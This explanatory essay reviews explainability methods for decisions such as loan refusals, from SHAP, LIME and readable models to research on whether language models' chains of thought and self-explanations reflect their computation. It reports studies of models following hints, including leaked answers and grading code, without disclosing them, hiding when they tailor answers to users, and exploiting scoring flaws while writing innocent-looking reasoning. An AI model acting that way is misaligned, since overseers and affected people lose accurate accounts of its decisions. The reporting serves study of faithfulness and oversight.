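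Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe two kinds of explanation that use sets of features instead of scores. The first gives the smallest sets that guarantee the result whatever the other features are. For this applicant, bad income or bad debts alone guarantee refusal under rule A, but rule B requires both. The second gives the smallest sets whose change could alter the result, which is both features under rule A and either one under rule B. These explanations do distinguish the two rules, but they are harder to compute for a large model because a guarantee has to cover every possible value of the remaining features.

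Létoffé and colleagues also give examples where SHAP scores are misleading. In one, a model has two yes-or-no features and always outputs 1 if the first is yes. If the first is no, the output is 1.5 when the second is yes and −0.5 when it is no. When both are yes, the first feature alone determines the output, and changing the second would make no difference. But SHAP gives the first feature a score of 0 and the second 0.25. The model's average output is 0.75. Learning the first feature raises the expected output by 0.25 if it is learned before the second and lowers it by 0.25 if it is learned after, and SHAP averages these two effects to 0.

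Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers any method, such as SHAP, whose values add up to the prediction and which treats features separately when they don't interact. If the models under consideration are about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, using these values to infer whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output is not reliably better than guessing. Two models can have the same values and behave in completely different ways. A value of zero also doesn't show that the model ignores a feature, though a study of clinical trials quoted in the paper assumed that it did.

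This is a worst-case result, because it requires a conclusion to hold for every model in the class. SHAP does well on the points model, where each feature adds or subtracts points. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in tests on eight standard datasets. They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times to find out. An applicant who wants to know whether paying off her debts would help should ask the bank to run her application with the debts removed.

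### Unstable and conflicting explanations

A local fit describes the model near one person and may be badly wrong about anyone else. Babic and colleagues compare it to a straight line that touches a curve at one point. If a local fit explains Steve's refusal mostly by his income, Stacey can't assume that income counts the same way for her.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, found an extreme case of this in a model that predicts loan defaults. They trained it on a public dataset of 32,581 applications and used SHAP to explain 100 of its predictions. Income pushed the predicted risk in the same direction in only 53 of them. Some of this variation was reasonable, since the same income can be high enough for a small loan but too low for a large one. But the bank can't use these explanations to say that low income raises risk in general.

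In the same study, SHAP ranked a previous default sixteenth of 17 features. The model relied heavily on the lender's grade for each loan, and earlier defaults had already lowered that grade. A refusal letter based on the SHAP values would leave out the applicant's past default. The letter could be accurate about the model but misleading about the decision as a whole.

Explanations can also change when the data is prepared differently. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then rounded people's ages to a few typical values without retraining the model. One version replaced every age below about 41 with 29. The model's yes-or-no prediction changed for at most 5.8 per cent of the 120 people tested. But depending on the rounding, between 45 and 94 per cent of them kept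 the same prediction while their SHAP value for age changed by more than repeat runs of SHAP would normally explain. The rankings of the features barely changed.

Patel shows that SHAP was in effect explaining the original model for a person of the rounded age, compared with other people of rounded ages. SHAP hadn't malfunctioned, but a reader who sees only the value for age can't tell that it used rounded ages. LIME uses a different random set of altered applications each time it runs, and its results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's when Patel reran it without changes. In four of the six versions, rounding moved LIME's value for age no more than rerunning it did.

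Different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often run into this. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In a second study, with 24 data scientists, 86 per cent of the responses came from participants who described an arbitrary way of choosing between explanations, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

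Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently. Home ownership came first in LIME's list and eleventh in SHAP's. Their system averaged the two sets of scores and passed the top results to a small language model, which wrote a paragraph for the loan officer. In the one case they audited, the paragraph read well but attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to start a business, although all three counted in his favour according to the scores. It also omitted the size of the loan, by far the largest factor. One case isn't enough to establish how often this happens.

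Some instability comes from the models themselves. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared models of credit card default in Taiwan and found that SHAP ranked the strongest and weakest features consistently, but its rankings of the others varied considerably. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that such instability is unavoidable when features are correlated. Suppose applicants with high incomes also have large savings. One trained model might rely mostly on income and another, equally accurate, mostly on savings. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves income and savings unordered. An applicant should prefer the ranking that is faithful to the model that refused her, even if the ranking would be different for the bank's next model.

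The bank supplying the explanation chooses the method, the comparison group, the settings and, with counterfactuals, which of many possible changes to mention. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that there is no single correct explanation to hold the bank to, so a bank that wants to avoid a challenge can find one that is hard to contest, without tampering with the method. A company can also deliberately make the explanations of an objectionable model look acceptable.

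Even an honestly chosen explanation can fail to help the applicant. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that advice to change a feature assumes that the feature corresponds to an action she can take, and that the model will stay the same while she takes it. If the bank tells her to earn more, she might change jobs and lose points for having a new employer. If she spends two years paying off her debts, the bank may have replaced the model by the time she reapplies.

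### What the explanations are good for

Under both rules, each bad feature accounts for half of the drop from approval to refusal, averaged over the two orders. This doesn't mean that fixing one feature will solve half the problem. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) defend post-hoc explanations along these lines, as statistics that summarise a complicated function much as an average summarises a set of data. A statistic can be correct and still mislead people who don't know what it measures.

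By that standard, they think counterfactual explanations do well, since everyone understands the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" They are more critical of SHAP and LIME. Both methods are supposed to show which features are important, but their results differ so much that they can't be measuring the same thing.

The explanations seem most useful to people looking for faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing correctly, but LIME showed that it was relying on words like "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. A developer who sees this knows that the program will probably fail on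 other posts and can test that directly, so the explanation doesn't have to be exactly right to be useful to her.

Mittelstadt and colleagues make a similar point by comparing these methods to Newton's physics, which engineers use because they know roughly when it becomes inaccurate. An applicant who receives a list of three factors does not know when such an explanation is inaccurate. Babic and colleagues go further and call LIME's output a rationalisation of the decision, which is part of their argument for asking for justifications instead.

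Recent evaluations suggest that the explanations carry real but patchy information about the models:

- *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) used a faithfulness score on which random explanations get about zero. On models of Californian house prices, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71. On models of wine quality, which used 11 correlated chemical measurements, they scored only 0.29 and 0.31.
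- *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features inside a language model. The scores correlated at between 0.25 and 0.28 with how much each feature mattered when the researchers altered it, but did not detectably track the direction of its effect.
- *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) found that, on average, 47 per cent of the inputs that SHAP marked as relevant had only zero-weight connections to the network's hidden layer, so they couldn't have influenced the result.

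These results are good enough to help a developer decide where to look, but they are a weak basis for telling someone why she was refused a loan.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that people who make important decisions should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she writes that "explanations must be wrong", because if an explanation matched the original model everywhere, nobody would need the original.

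An explanation can predict a model's decisions well while using different features, like the letter that blamed debt for refusals based on postcode. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

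COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin compares it with a set of rules that a machine-learning program called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
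- The person has more than three previous offences.

Otherwise, the rules predict no arrest. They are about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data. A defendant can check in a few seconds whether the court applied them correctly, and can see that they don't use the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS doesn't use it either, though Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. The rules are also less exposed to clerical errors. If a clerk gets 1 per cent of entries wrong, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

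The rules can be readable and still be unfair. Many people would object to holding a defendant's age and sex against him, but readable rules at least let them see that this is happening.

Rudin argues that opaque models are often no more accurate than readable ones when the data consist of meaningful items such as age or income. Pratama and Tseng's results show that this isn't always the case. Logistic regression, a standard method that gives each feature a fixed weight, ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 87 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for their complex model. At the cut-offs they chose, logistic regression would have wrongly rejected 570 of 5,095 good applicants, compared with 40 for the complex model.

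But they didn't test CORELS or any similar method, so a more accurate readable model might have closed much of the gap. Rudin also expects developers to improve a readable model by studying its mistakes and cleaning up the data, and a single comparison on fixed data can't measure that improvement. She admits that building such models takes expertise and a lot of computing. She proposes that companies selling opaque models should at least have to report how accurate a readable alternative would be.

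Rudin's argument is weakest for images and text. An applicant's income means something by itself, but a single pixel doesn't, so a short list of rules about pixels would be neither accurate nor informative. Rudin believes developers can make image models readable in some ways without losing accuracy. She dismisses the usual substitute, a map that highlights the parts of a picture a model relied on. In one of her examples, the map for why a photograph might show a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map for why it might show a flute. Babic and colleagues doubt that readable models can be scaled up to replace large general-purpose models that work with text and images, and suggest that in some cases there may be no simple model that performs as well.

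## Reasoning a language model writes before its answer

People can't read a large language model as they can a short list of rules, but the model can write out its reasoning in ordinary sentences before it answers. This text, called a chain of thought, has an advantage over a SHAP score because the model can use it to reach the answer, whereas a SHAP score is calculated after the prediction and can't have affected it. If the chain of thought showed everything that mattered to the answer, it would be close to an audit trail.

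Many researchers treat the reasoning a language model writes before its answer as an explanation of how it reached that answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning. In 21.7 per cent of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, the central claims relied on the written reasoning accurately reflecting the model's computation.

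### How written steps can cause an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It runs the whole text so far through its layers of calculation and gives every possible next token a probability. Software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer version, so everything the model has written is part of its input for the next token.

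Barez and colleagues give the example of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres long. A model asked for the perimeter typically works out that the third side is 13 centimetres, writes this down, and adds the three sides to get 30. When it does the addition, it can read the 13 instead of calculating it again. If someone changed the 13 to a 14 before the addition, the model might well write 31.

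But the model can still read the question, so information can reach the answer without going through the written steps. It may have seen this triangle many times in training and might have answered 30 whatever steps it wrote. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* shows the two routes in a diagram, with one path from the question through the chain of thought to the answer, and another straight from the question to the answer.

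When writing before an answer helps a model, the meaning of the words may not be the reason. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which adding meaningless tokens, such as rows of dots, before the answer let models solve problems they had previously failed. Each extra token gives the model another round of calculation, regardless of its content.

### The hint experiment

Researchers can learn what a chain of thought omits by adding something to the question that changes the model's answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose right answers were always in the same position, then asked a new question whose right answer was in a different position. The models often chose the option in the position that had been right in the examples.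 As Barez and colleagues recount, the models wrote detailed arguments for these wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern, much like the shoppers who chose the right-most stockings. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the method to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The experiment has four steps:

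1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought in those cases mentions the hint and relies on it.

Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint:

- The user says which option he thinks is right.
- The transcript shows the model having already given the hinted answer.
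- A black square marks the right option in ten example questions, and the hinted option in the real one.
- Tags attached to the question contain an answer key.
- A piece of grading code gives away the expected answer.
- A message tells the model that it has gained unauthorised access to the answer.

Some models would have switched without a hint, so Chen and colleagues corrected for chance. Let p be the share of answers that move to the hinted option, q the share that move to some other new option, and n the number of options. If chance spreads switches evenly, each of the n − 2 other new options receives q/(n − 2) of the answers by luck, and so does the hinted one. The share of switches to the hinted option that the hint really caused is then

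α = 1 − q / [(n − 2) × p]

and the corrected disclosure rate is the raw rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 100 per cent. Suppose that, of 100 four-option questions, 30 answers move to the hinted option and 8 move to one of the other two. Chance accounts for about 4 of the 30, so α is 26/30. If 6 of the 30 chains disclose the hint, the raw rate is 20 per cent and the corrected rate is 6/26, or 23 per cent.

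On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Claude's rate was 44 per cent lower on a set of graduate-level science questions than on a broader and easier set of exam questions, and R1's was 32 per cent lower.

Written reasoning can look careful even when it leaves out a hint the model used. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps, including an intermediate value of 0.8, and arrived at 4. The researchers traced its internal calculations and found that it had worked backwards from 4 to choose the 0.8.

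### Results from 2026

How often models disclose a hint varies widely. Young ran the experiment on twelve open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash disclosed the hint 39.7 per cent of the time when it changed its answer, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so 89.9 per cent of the time. Model size had little to do with the differences, since QwQ and OLMo 3.1, which each have 32 billion parameters, disclosed it 56.3 and 81.0 per cent of the time.

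DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study, almost twice its score in 2025. Young suggests that R1 may have changed since then, that his hints were more explicit, and that his judge, another language model, applied a broader definition of acknowledging a hint. The choice of judge matters most when a hint appeals to an expert. A method that mostly looked for key phrases found that 97.3 per cent of the affected chains acknowledged the Stanford professor cited in the hint. When the judge assessed whether the chain relied on the professor's opinion, the figure was 53.9 per cent. Many chains apparently mentioned the professor and then gave other reasons for the answer.

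The kind of hint also affects how often models disclose it, but the effect varies between studies. The models Young tested disclosed 79.4 per cent of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, a higher rate than for any other kind. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models acknowledged leaked answers only 1 to 3 per cent of the time. These rates evidently depend so much on the wording of the hints and the choice of models that none of them is a general measure of how reliably a chain of thought discloses what influenced the answer.

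The widely quoted figures in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) are easy to misread. Mehta gave eleven models questions with misleading hints. Under ordinary instructions, their responses mentioned the hint in only 20.7 per cent of 1,908 trials, but when asked afterwards whether they had noticed it, they answered yes in 99.4 per cent. Mehta concludes that models see hints and choose not to report them.

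However, the 20.7 per cent figure covers every trial, including those in which the hint had no effect. In one such trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered that GDP stands for gross domestic product, despite a tag that marked another option as verified. Its reasoning didn't mention the tag, but didn't need to, since the tag hadn't changed its answer. Across all conditions in the main experiment, models chose the hinted option in only 22 per cent of trials.

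The 99.4 per cent figure is also doubtful. Mehta accepts that models may have said they noticed a hint because the question suggested there was one. In a separate test, he told models to look for hints in questions that had none, and they reported finding hints 68.2 per cent of the time. His breakdown of the results also lists 382 answers that followed a hint without mentioning it, and in 317 of them the model's later reply counts as a denial. This seems inconsistent with models almost always admitting they noticed the hint, unless in those cases they admitted seeing it but denied that it had influenced them.

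### Cues that arrive through tools

In all these experiments, the hint is part of what the user sends. A language model working as an agent also reads emails, files and web pages that it fetches with software tools, and any of these might influence it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, using questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county board should vote to resettle Afghan refugees. Each question came with text that revealed the user's leanings, either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. They put the same text sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in the result of a tool call.

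One study examined answers that took the user's side and checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. All fifteen models tested stated such a decision less often when the material came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points depending on the model. They also did so less often when they had to infer the user's views. Instructing the models to say where each piece of information came from and how it had shaped the answer narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models disclosed less about what they had read in the user's message.

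Some of these chains of thought may not mention tailoring the answer to the user because no tailoring took place. The experiment used material supporting each side of every question, so a model that ignored the material and always took the same side would agree with the user half the time. The models sided with the user in 43 to 58 per cent of the answers counted. Gema and colleagues reduced the problem by excluding questions on which a model took a firm position without any material. But if tool results influence models less than messages do, more of the agreement in the tool condition is coincidence.

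Another test measured how much reading the chain of thought would help a supervisor. A second language model tried to identify which answers had been tailored, first from the question and answer alone and then with the chain of thought added. The chain of thought helped slightly when the cue was in the user's message, but made no clear difference when the cue came from a tool.

### When users see only a summary

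Many current products don't show the chain of thought itself. The newer Claude models, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini models give outsiders a summary of it, which makes newer results hard to compare with those from 2025.

Anthropic had reported that its recent models hardly used hints any more, which made the 2025 test uninformative. In August 2026, researchers repeated the test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family. All of them still followed some hints, though the newer Claude models followed fewer than the models tested in 2025. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely disclosed them. But the researchers could read only summaries of these models' reasoning, so they couldn't tell whether the hint was missing from the chain of thought itself or only from the summary.

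A summary that mentions a hint is fairly good evidence that the chain mentioned it too, but the lack of a mention is much weaker evidence that the chain left it out, because summaries omit things. For the loan applicant, summarizing adds another stage at which her postcode could be left out. If the bank kept only the summaries, an auditor couldn't later find out at which stage that had happened.

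The re-run also casts doubt on some of the earlier numbers. All thirty models disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points, but part of this gap comes from the test's design. A right hint counts only if the model got the question wrong without it, and the model may get such a question right on another attempt without using the hint. The correction for chance misses these cases because it assumes that lucky switches are spread evenly across the options. When the researchers removed every question that a model had answered correctly at least once in five unaided attempts, the gap shrank to 19 points. They also had two models judge the same DeepSeek R1 chains. Claude 3 Opus, the older model, gave a disclosure rate close to the 39 per cent reported in 2025, but the newer Claude Opus 4.8 gave a much higher one.

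Users who see only the final answer learn even less. In Young's study, key phrases from the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young calls this suppression, but the answers may leave out the hint just to be brief, since someone who asks a multiple-choice question mostly wants the answer.

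### Deleting steps

The hint experiment looks for causes that the text leaves out. Researchers can also test whether the steps in the text affected the answer, by deleting them one at a time and asking the model to answer again. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) begins with the case of a 61-year-old man who falls ill two weeks after doctors pass a catheter into his heart. Claude Opus 4.6 lists his symptoms, including a mottled rash, kidney damage and a raised count of one type of white blood cell, and at the eleventh step diagnoses cholesterol embolisation, in which bits of cholesterol block small blood vessels. Across 486 medical questions like this one, removing any single step changed the model's answer less than 2 per cent of the time.

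Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning of this kind decorative when the model would also have been about as accurate without writing anything. That may be right in some cases, but the answer can stay the same for other reasons. The rash and the kidney damage might be enough for the diagnosis without the blood count. The model can also reread the blood count in the question. Barez and colleagues cite research showing that when one route through a network is blocked, another can take over. In their example, a model that has lost the step "144 = 12 × 12" still answers that the square root of 144 is 12.

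The test also leaves the later steps in place, and they may already contain the deleted step's result. In the triangle problem, suppose someone deletes the step that works out the third side. The next step still reads 5 + 12 + 13 = 30, so the model still answers 30, even though the 13 came from the deleted step. A fairer test would delete the step and have the model rewrite everything after it.

Checking whether a model's answer changes when one written step is deleted can be misleading. On school maths problems, writing out its steps raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy by 55 percentage points, so the text as a whole clearly mattered, but deleting a single step changed its answer only 3.6 per cent of the time.

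Basu and Chakraborty reject redundancy as a general explanation. They argue that if a model has k separate routes to an answer, each sufficient on its own, then at most 1/k of its steps can be necessary. Deleting a step from GPT-5.4's reasoning about whether a film review was positive changed the answer 0.1 per cent of the time. They infer that the model would need at least 1,000 separate routes, which is absurd. But their inequality gives 1,000 as the largest possible number of routes, not the smallest. Two would be enough, because if a step in one route were deleted, the other would still lead to the same answer.

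A changed answer can also mislead. OpenAI's o4-mini did best in the study, and deleting a step from its reasoning about film reviews changed its answer 88 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave it only one step, it returned to its original answer just 1.6 per cent of the time. Because a review is either positive or negative, random guessing would have matched the original answer about half the time. Most likely, o4-mini often gave no usable answer when its chain of thought was incomplete. That would show that the model needs complete text, but not that it had relied on each step.

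### Whether silence makes the text unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava accept that models often fail to mention hints. In their tests of three small models, when a model switched its answer after being given a hint, its chain of thought left out the hint at least 80 per cent of the time. They argue that this doesn't make the chains unfaithful, because a compressed account can be incomplete without being false.

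They ran other tests on the chains of thought that had failed the hint test. When they replaced the whole chain with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent in one, so in those cases the chain had affected it. They also generated 128 responses to each question and calculated the chance that a batch of responses would mention the hint at least once. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance for a batch of 16 was close to 90 per cent with Google's Gemma 3 4B, but below 50 per cent with the other two models. When the hint was a black square or an answer key, larger batches hardly raised the chance.

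The 90 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13 per cent of its responses would mention it at least once in 16 tries about 89 per cent of the time, but someone who applies for a loan gets only one response. The judge that looked for mentions was also unreliable. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and even a few false alarms can inflate the share of cases with at least one reported mention in 16 responses. The flat results for squares and answer keys seem more informative, because they suggest that some omissions have little to do with space or chance.

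Their best evidence comes from separating the two routes to the answer. Let x be the plain question and x′ the same question with a hint. Let c and c′ be the chains of thought that the model writes for each, where c′ doesn't mention the hint. If p(x, c) is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading x and c, then

- direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)
- indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

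The direct effect is the change in the model's answers when the hint is added to the question but the old chain of reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the question stays plain but the chain is replaced with one the model wrote under the hint's influence. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The chains therefore helped push the models towards the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. When the hint was an answer key, the direct effect was usually larger.

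This shows that a chain of thought can affect the answer, but not that it accurately describes how the answer was reached. Suppose a bank manager tells a clerk to find grounds for refusing an applicant, and the clerk writes a memo about her debts. A colleague who doesn't know about the instruction reads the memo and refuses the loan. The memo caused the refusal, but the applicant would learn more about why she was refused from hearing about the manager's instruction.

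The disagreement is partly about what "faithful" means. Barez and colleagues don't expect a chain of thought to report every calculation, but they do expect it to include every critical cause. By their definition, a chain that leaves out a decisive hint is unfaithful even if the rest is accurate. Zaman and Srivastava treat such an omission as a separate fault from unfaithfulness. Barez and colleagues reply briefly that hint tests may overstate the problem, but that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. Both sides can agree that these chains omit a real cause, and that a chain can do this without giving a false one. The omission matters to the applicant because if the text leaves out her postcode, she doesn't know what to challenge.

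### Tasks that need written steps

A language model can react to a postcode, a professor's opinion or a leaked answer without writing anything down, but it can't do a long calculation that way because it performs only a fixed amount of computation for each token. To add up an applicant's debts across twelve accounts and compare the total with her income, it will probably need to write down some running totals, and its answer will depend on them.

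The same model can need the steps for one task but not for another. In Basu and Chakraborty's study, writing steps raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy by 55 points on maths but lowered it by one point on judging film reviews. Models are also more likely to mention hints that feed into a calculation. In *Unspoken Hints*, models acknowledged more than 80 per cent of the hints that supplied a correct equation, presumably because they had to use the equation in their working.

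A hint can remove the need for written steps, even on a hard question. A model that can't solve a graduate physics problem can still copy an answer from a tag without any working. This argument is therefore compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that models disclosed fewer hints on harder questions.

Even steps that are necessary for the answer may not show exactly what the model did. Barez and colleagues describe cases in which a model makes a mistake and later corrects it with no mention of the correction. For example, it might write that a triangle's third side is 16 centimetres, then use 13 in the sum. A reader who followed the steps literally would get a different answer, so the model must have got the 13 from somewhere other than the text.

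The chain of thought is therefore most trustworthy about the parts of a decision that took working out, and least trustworthy about simple influences such as a name, a religion or a postcode. In a single loan decision, the running totals could be accurate and necessary while the postcode determines how strictly the model judges the result. That would fit the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 4 rarely mentioned religion when its decision changed along with the applicant's religion.

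An auditor can still learn a lot by reading these texts. If a chain of thought says that the applicant's postcode makes her a bad risk, the auditor has a strong lead and can test it by changing the postcode. The auditor should run the same test even if the chain doesn't mention the postcode. Reading is more useful for detecting misconduct that takes planning, because a model may have to write the plan down to carry it out. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which chains of thought revealed that models were exploiting flaws in how their tasks were scored. When the researchers also rewarded innocent-looking chains, the models learned to write them while continuing to cheat. A bank that trained its model to write reasoning its compliance staff would approve of could have the same problem.

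## Explanations a language model gives after its answer

If a bank uses a language model to decide loan applications, an applicant or auditor can ask the model why it rejected an application, and it will usually reply with a fluent paragraph. The model writes this self-explanation after the decision, so unlike a chain of thought, it can't have helped produce the decision and can only describe it, correctly or incorrectly.

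To write its explanation, the model runs again on a text that now contains the application, its own answer and the request for reasons. It could write a good explanation by treating the refusal as somebody else's and working out what would justify it, like the employee who opens the file and notices a debt ratio of 45 per cent. A model can even be led to explain an answer it never gave. For some measurements, Eftekharizadeh inserted a wrong answer as if the model had given it, asked why it had chosen that option, and let it continue. People have similarly explained why they chose a photograph they had actually rejected.

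When a language model explains a refusal, it can use some of the calculation behind it, but nothing forces it to. As the model reads an application, it computes a long list of numbers at each token, and it can draw on those numbers when it processes later tokens, including those of the explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues' argument that language models have no access to the processes that generate their answers therefore seems too strong.

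### How a model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared a model's explanation of a calculation with the calculation itself. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

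The researchers found two parallel paths inside the model. One estimated the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a result near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5, without either path carrying a 1.

The model's account is right that the 6 and the 9 mattered, but the carried 1 appears to be made up, and the account leaves out the rough estimate. It still fully justifies the answer, because anyone can use it to check that 95 is correct. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums separately, as training adjusted its calculations until the answers were right. Nothing in this training made the explanations match the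 calculations.

To find the paths, the researchers used a method from a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*. A language model's neurons are hard to interpret because each has many unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name. To see what a feature did when the model added numbers, for example, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked at which ones activated it. They then drew a graph of how the active features had influenced one another as the model produced its answer, and removed the parts that contributed little.

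The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers tested its predictions on the original model by suppressing or swapping features. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active elsewhere, including in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To supply the year, the model had to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, which gives 1995. When they swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, the year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature is labeled correctly.

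Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes capture a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graph doesn't show how the model chose which earlier tokens to draw on, and it collects everything the imitation got wrong into "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. Those nodes could conceivably include a step where the model carried the 1. The researchers also traced how the model produced the 95 but not how it produced the explanation, so their account of where the explanation came from is a reasonable guess.

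Changing a model's written working can also change how the model calculates. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in writing, then changed a digit in its working. On average, the model's next output reflected the changed digit only 39.3 per cent of the time, which suggests that it often did not use its written working. But for one step that they examined closely, the model did follow the change when they made it in the network's middle layers instead of in the text. They think the early layers detect the mistake and redirect the calculation to avoid it. If so, a step that the model normally relies on can appear unused when someone changes it.

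### Supplying the missing fact

An auditor who can't trace a model's internals can still test some of its stated reasons. When a language model explains why it rejected a candidate, it often names a fact that the candidate's profile lacks. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) added that fact to the profile and asked the model to choose again.

In one case, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was asked which of two films had the director who died later, and was given short profiles of six films to choose from. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and wrote that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying that the director had died in 2010. The sentence was false, but the model's stated reason was only that the date was missing. The model switched to *The Hole in the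 Wall* and cited the new sentence. When the added sentence was about Chilean football, the model kept its original choice. The missing date therefore seems to have affected the answer, although it was an odd reason to give, because the question wasn't about *The Hole in the Wall*.

Rastogi also added both sentences to the profile of another candidate, which the model had never mentioned. The table compares the edits in pairs. In each cell, the first number is how many questions had only the first edit move the model's choice to the edited candidate, and the second is how many had only the second edit do so. An asterisk marks a difference that remained significant after correcting for twelve tests.

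| Edits compared | Three models, four candidates | Three other models, four candidates | First three models, six candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact v. irrelevant sentence, both on the rejected candidate | 25 v. 7* | 10 v. 6 | 32 v. 15 |
| Missing fact v. irrelevant sentence, both on the unmentioned candidate | 17 v. 6 | 13 v. 4 | 22 v. 5* |
| Missing fact on the rejected v. the unmentioned candidate | 34 v. 18 | 15 v. 18 | 51 v. 25* |
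| Irrelevant sentence on the rejected v. the unmentioned candidate | 19 v. 9 | 11 v. 9 | 36 v. 9* |

In all six comparisons in the top two rows, the missing fact changed more choices than the irrelevant sentence, so the sentence's content probably made some difference. But only two of the six results remained significant after the correction, and one of those depended on a single model. The effect was also small. In the first run, for example, the 25 came from about 380 questions.

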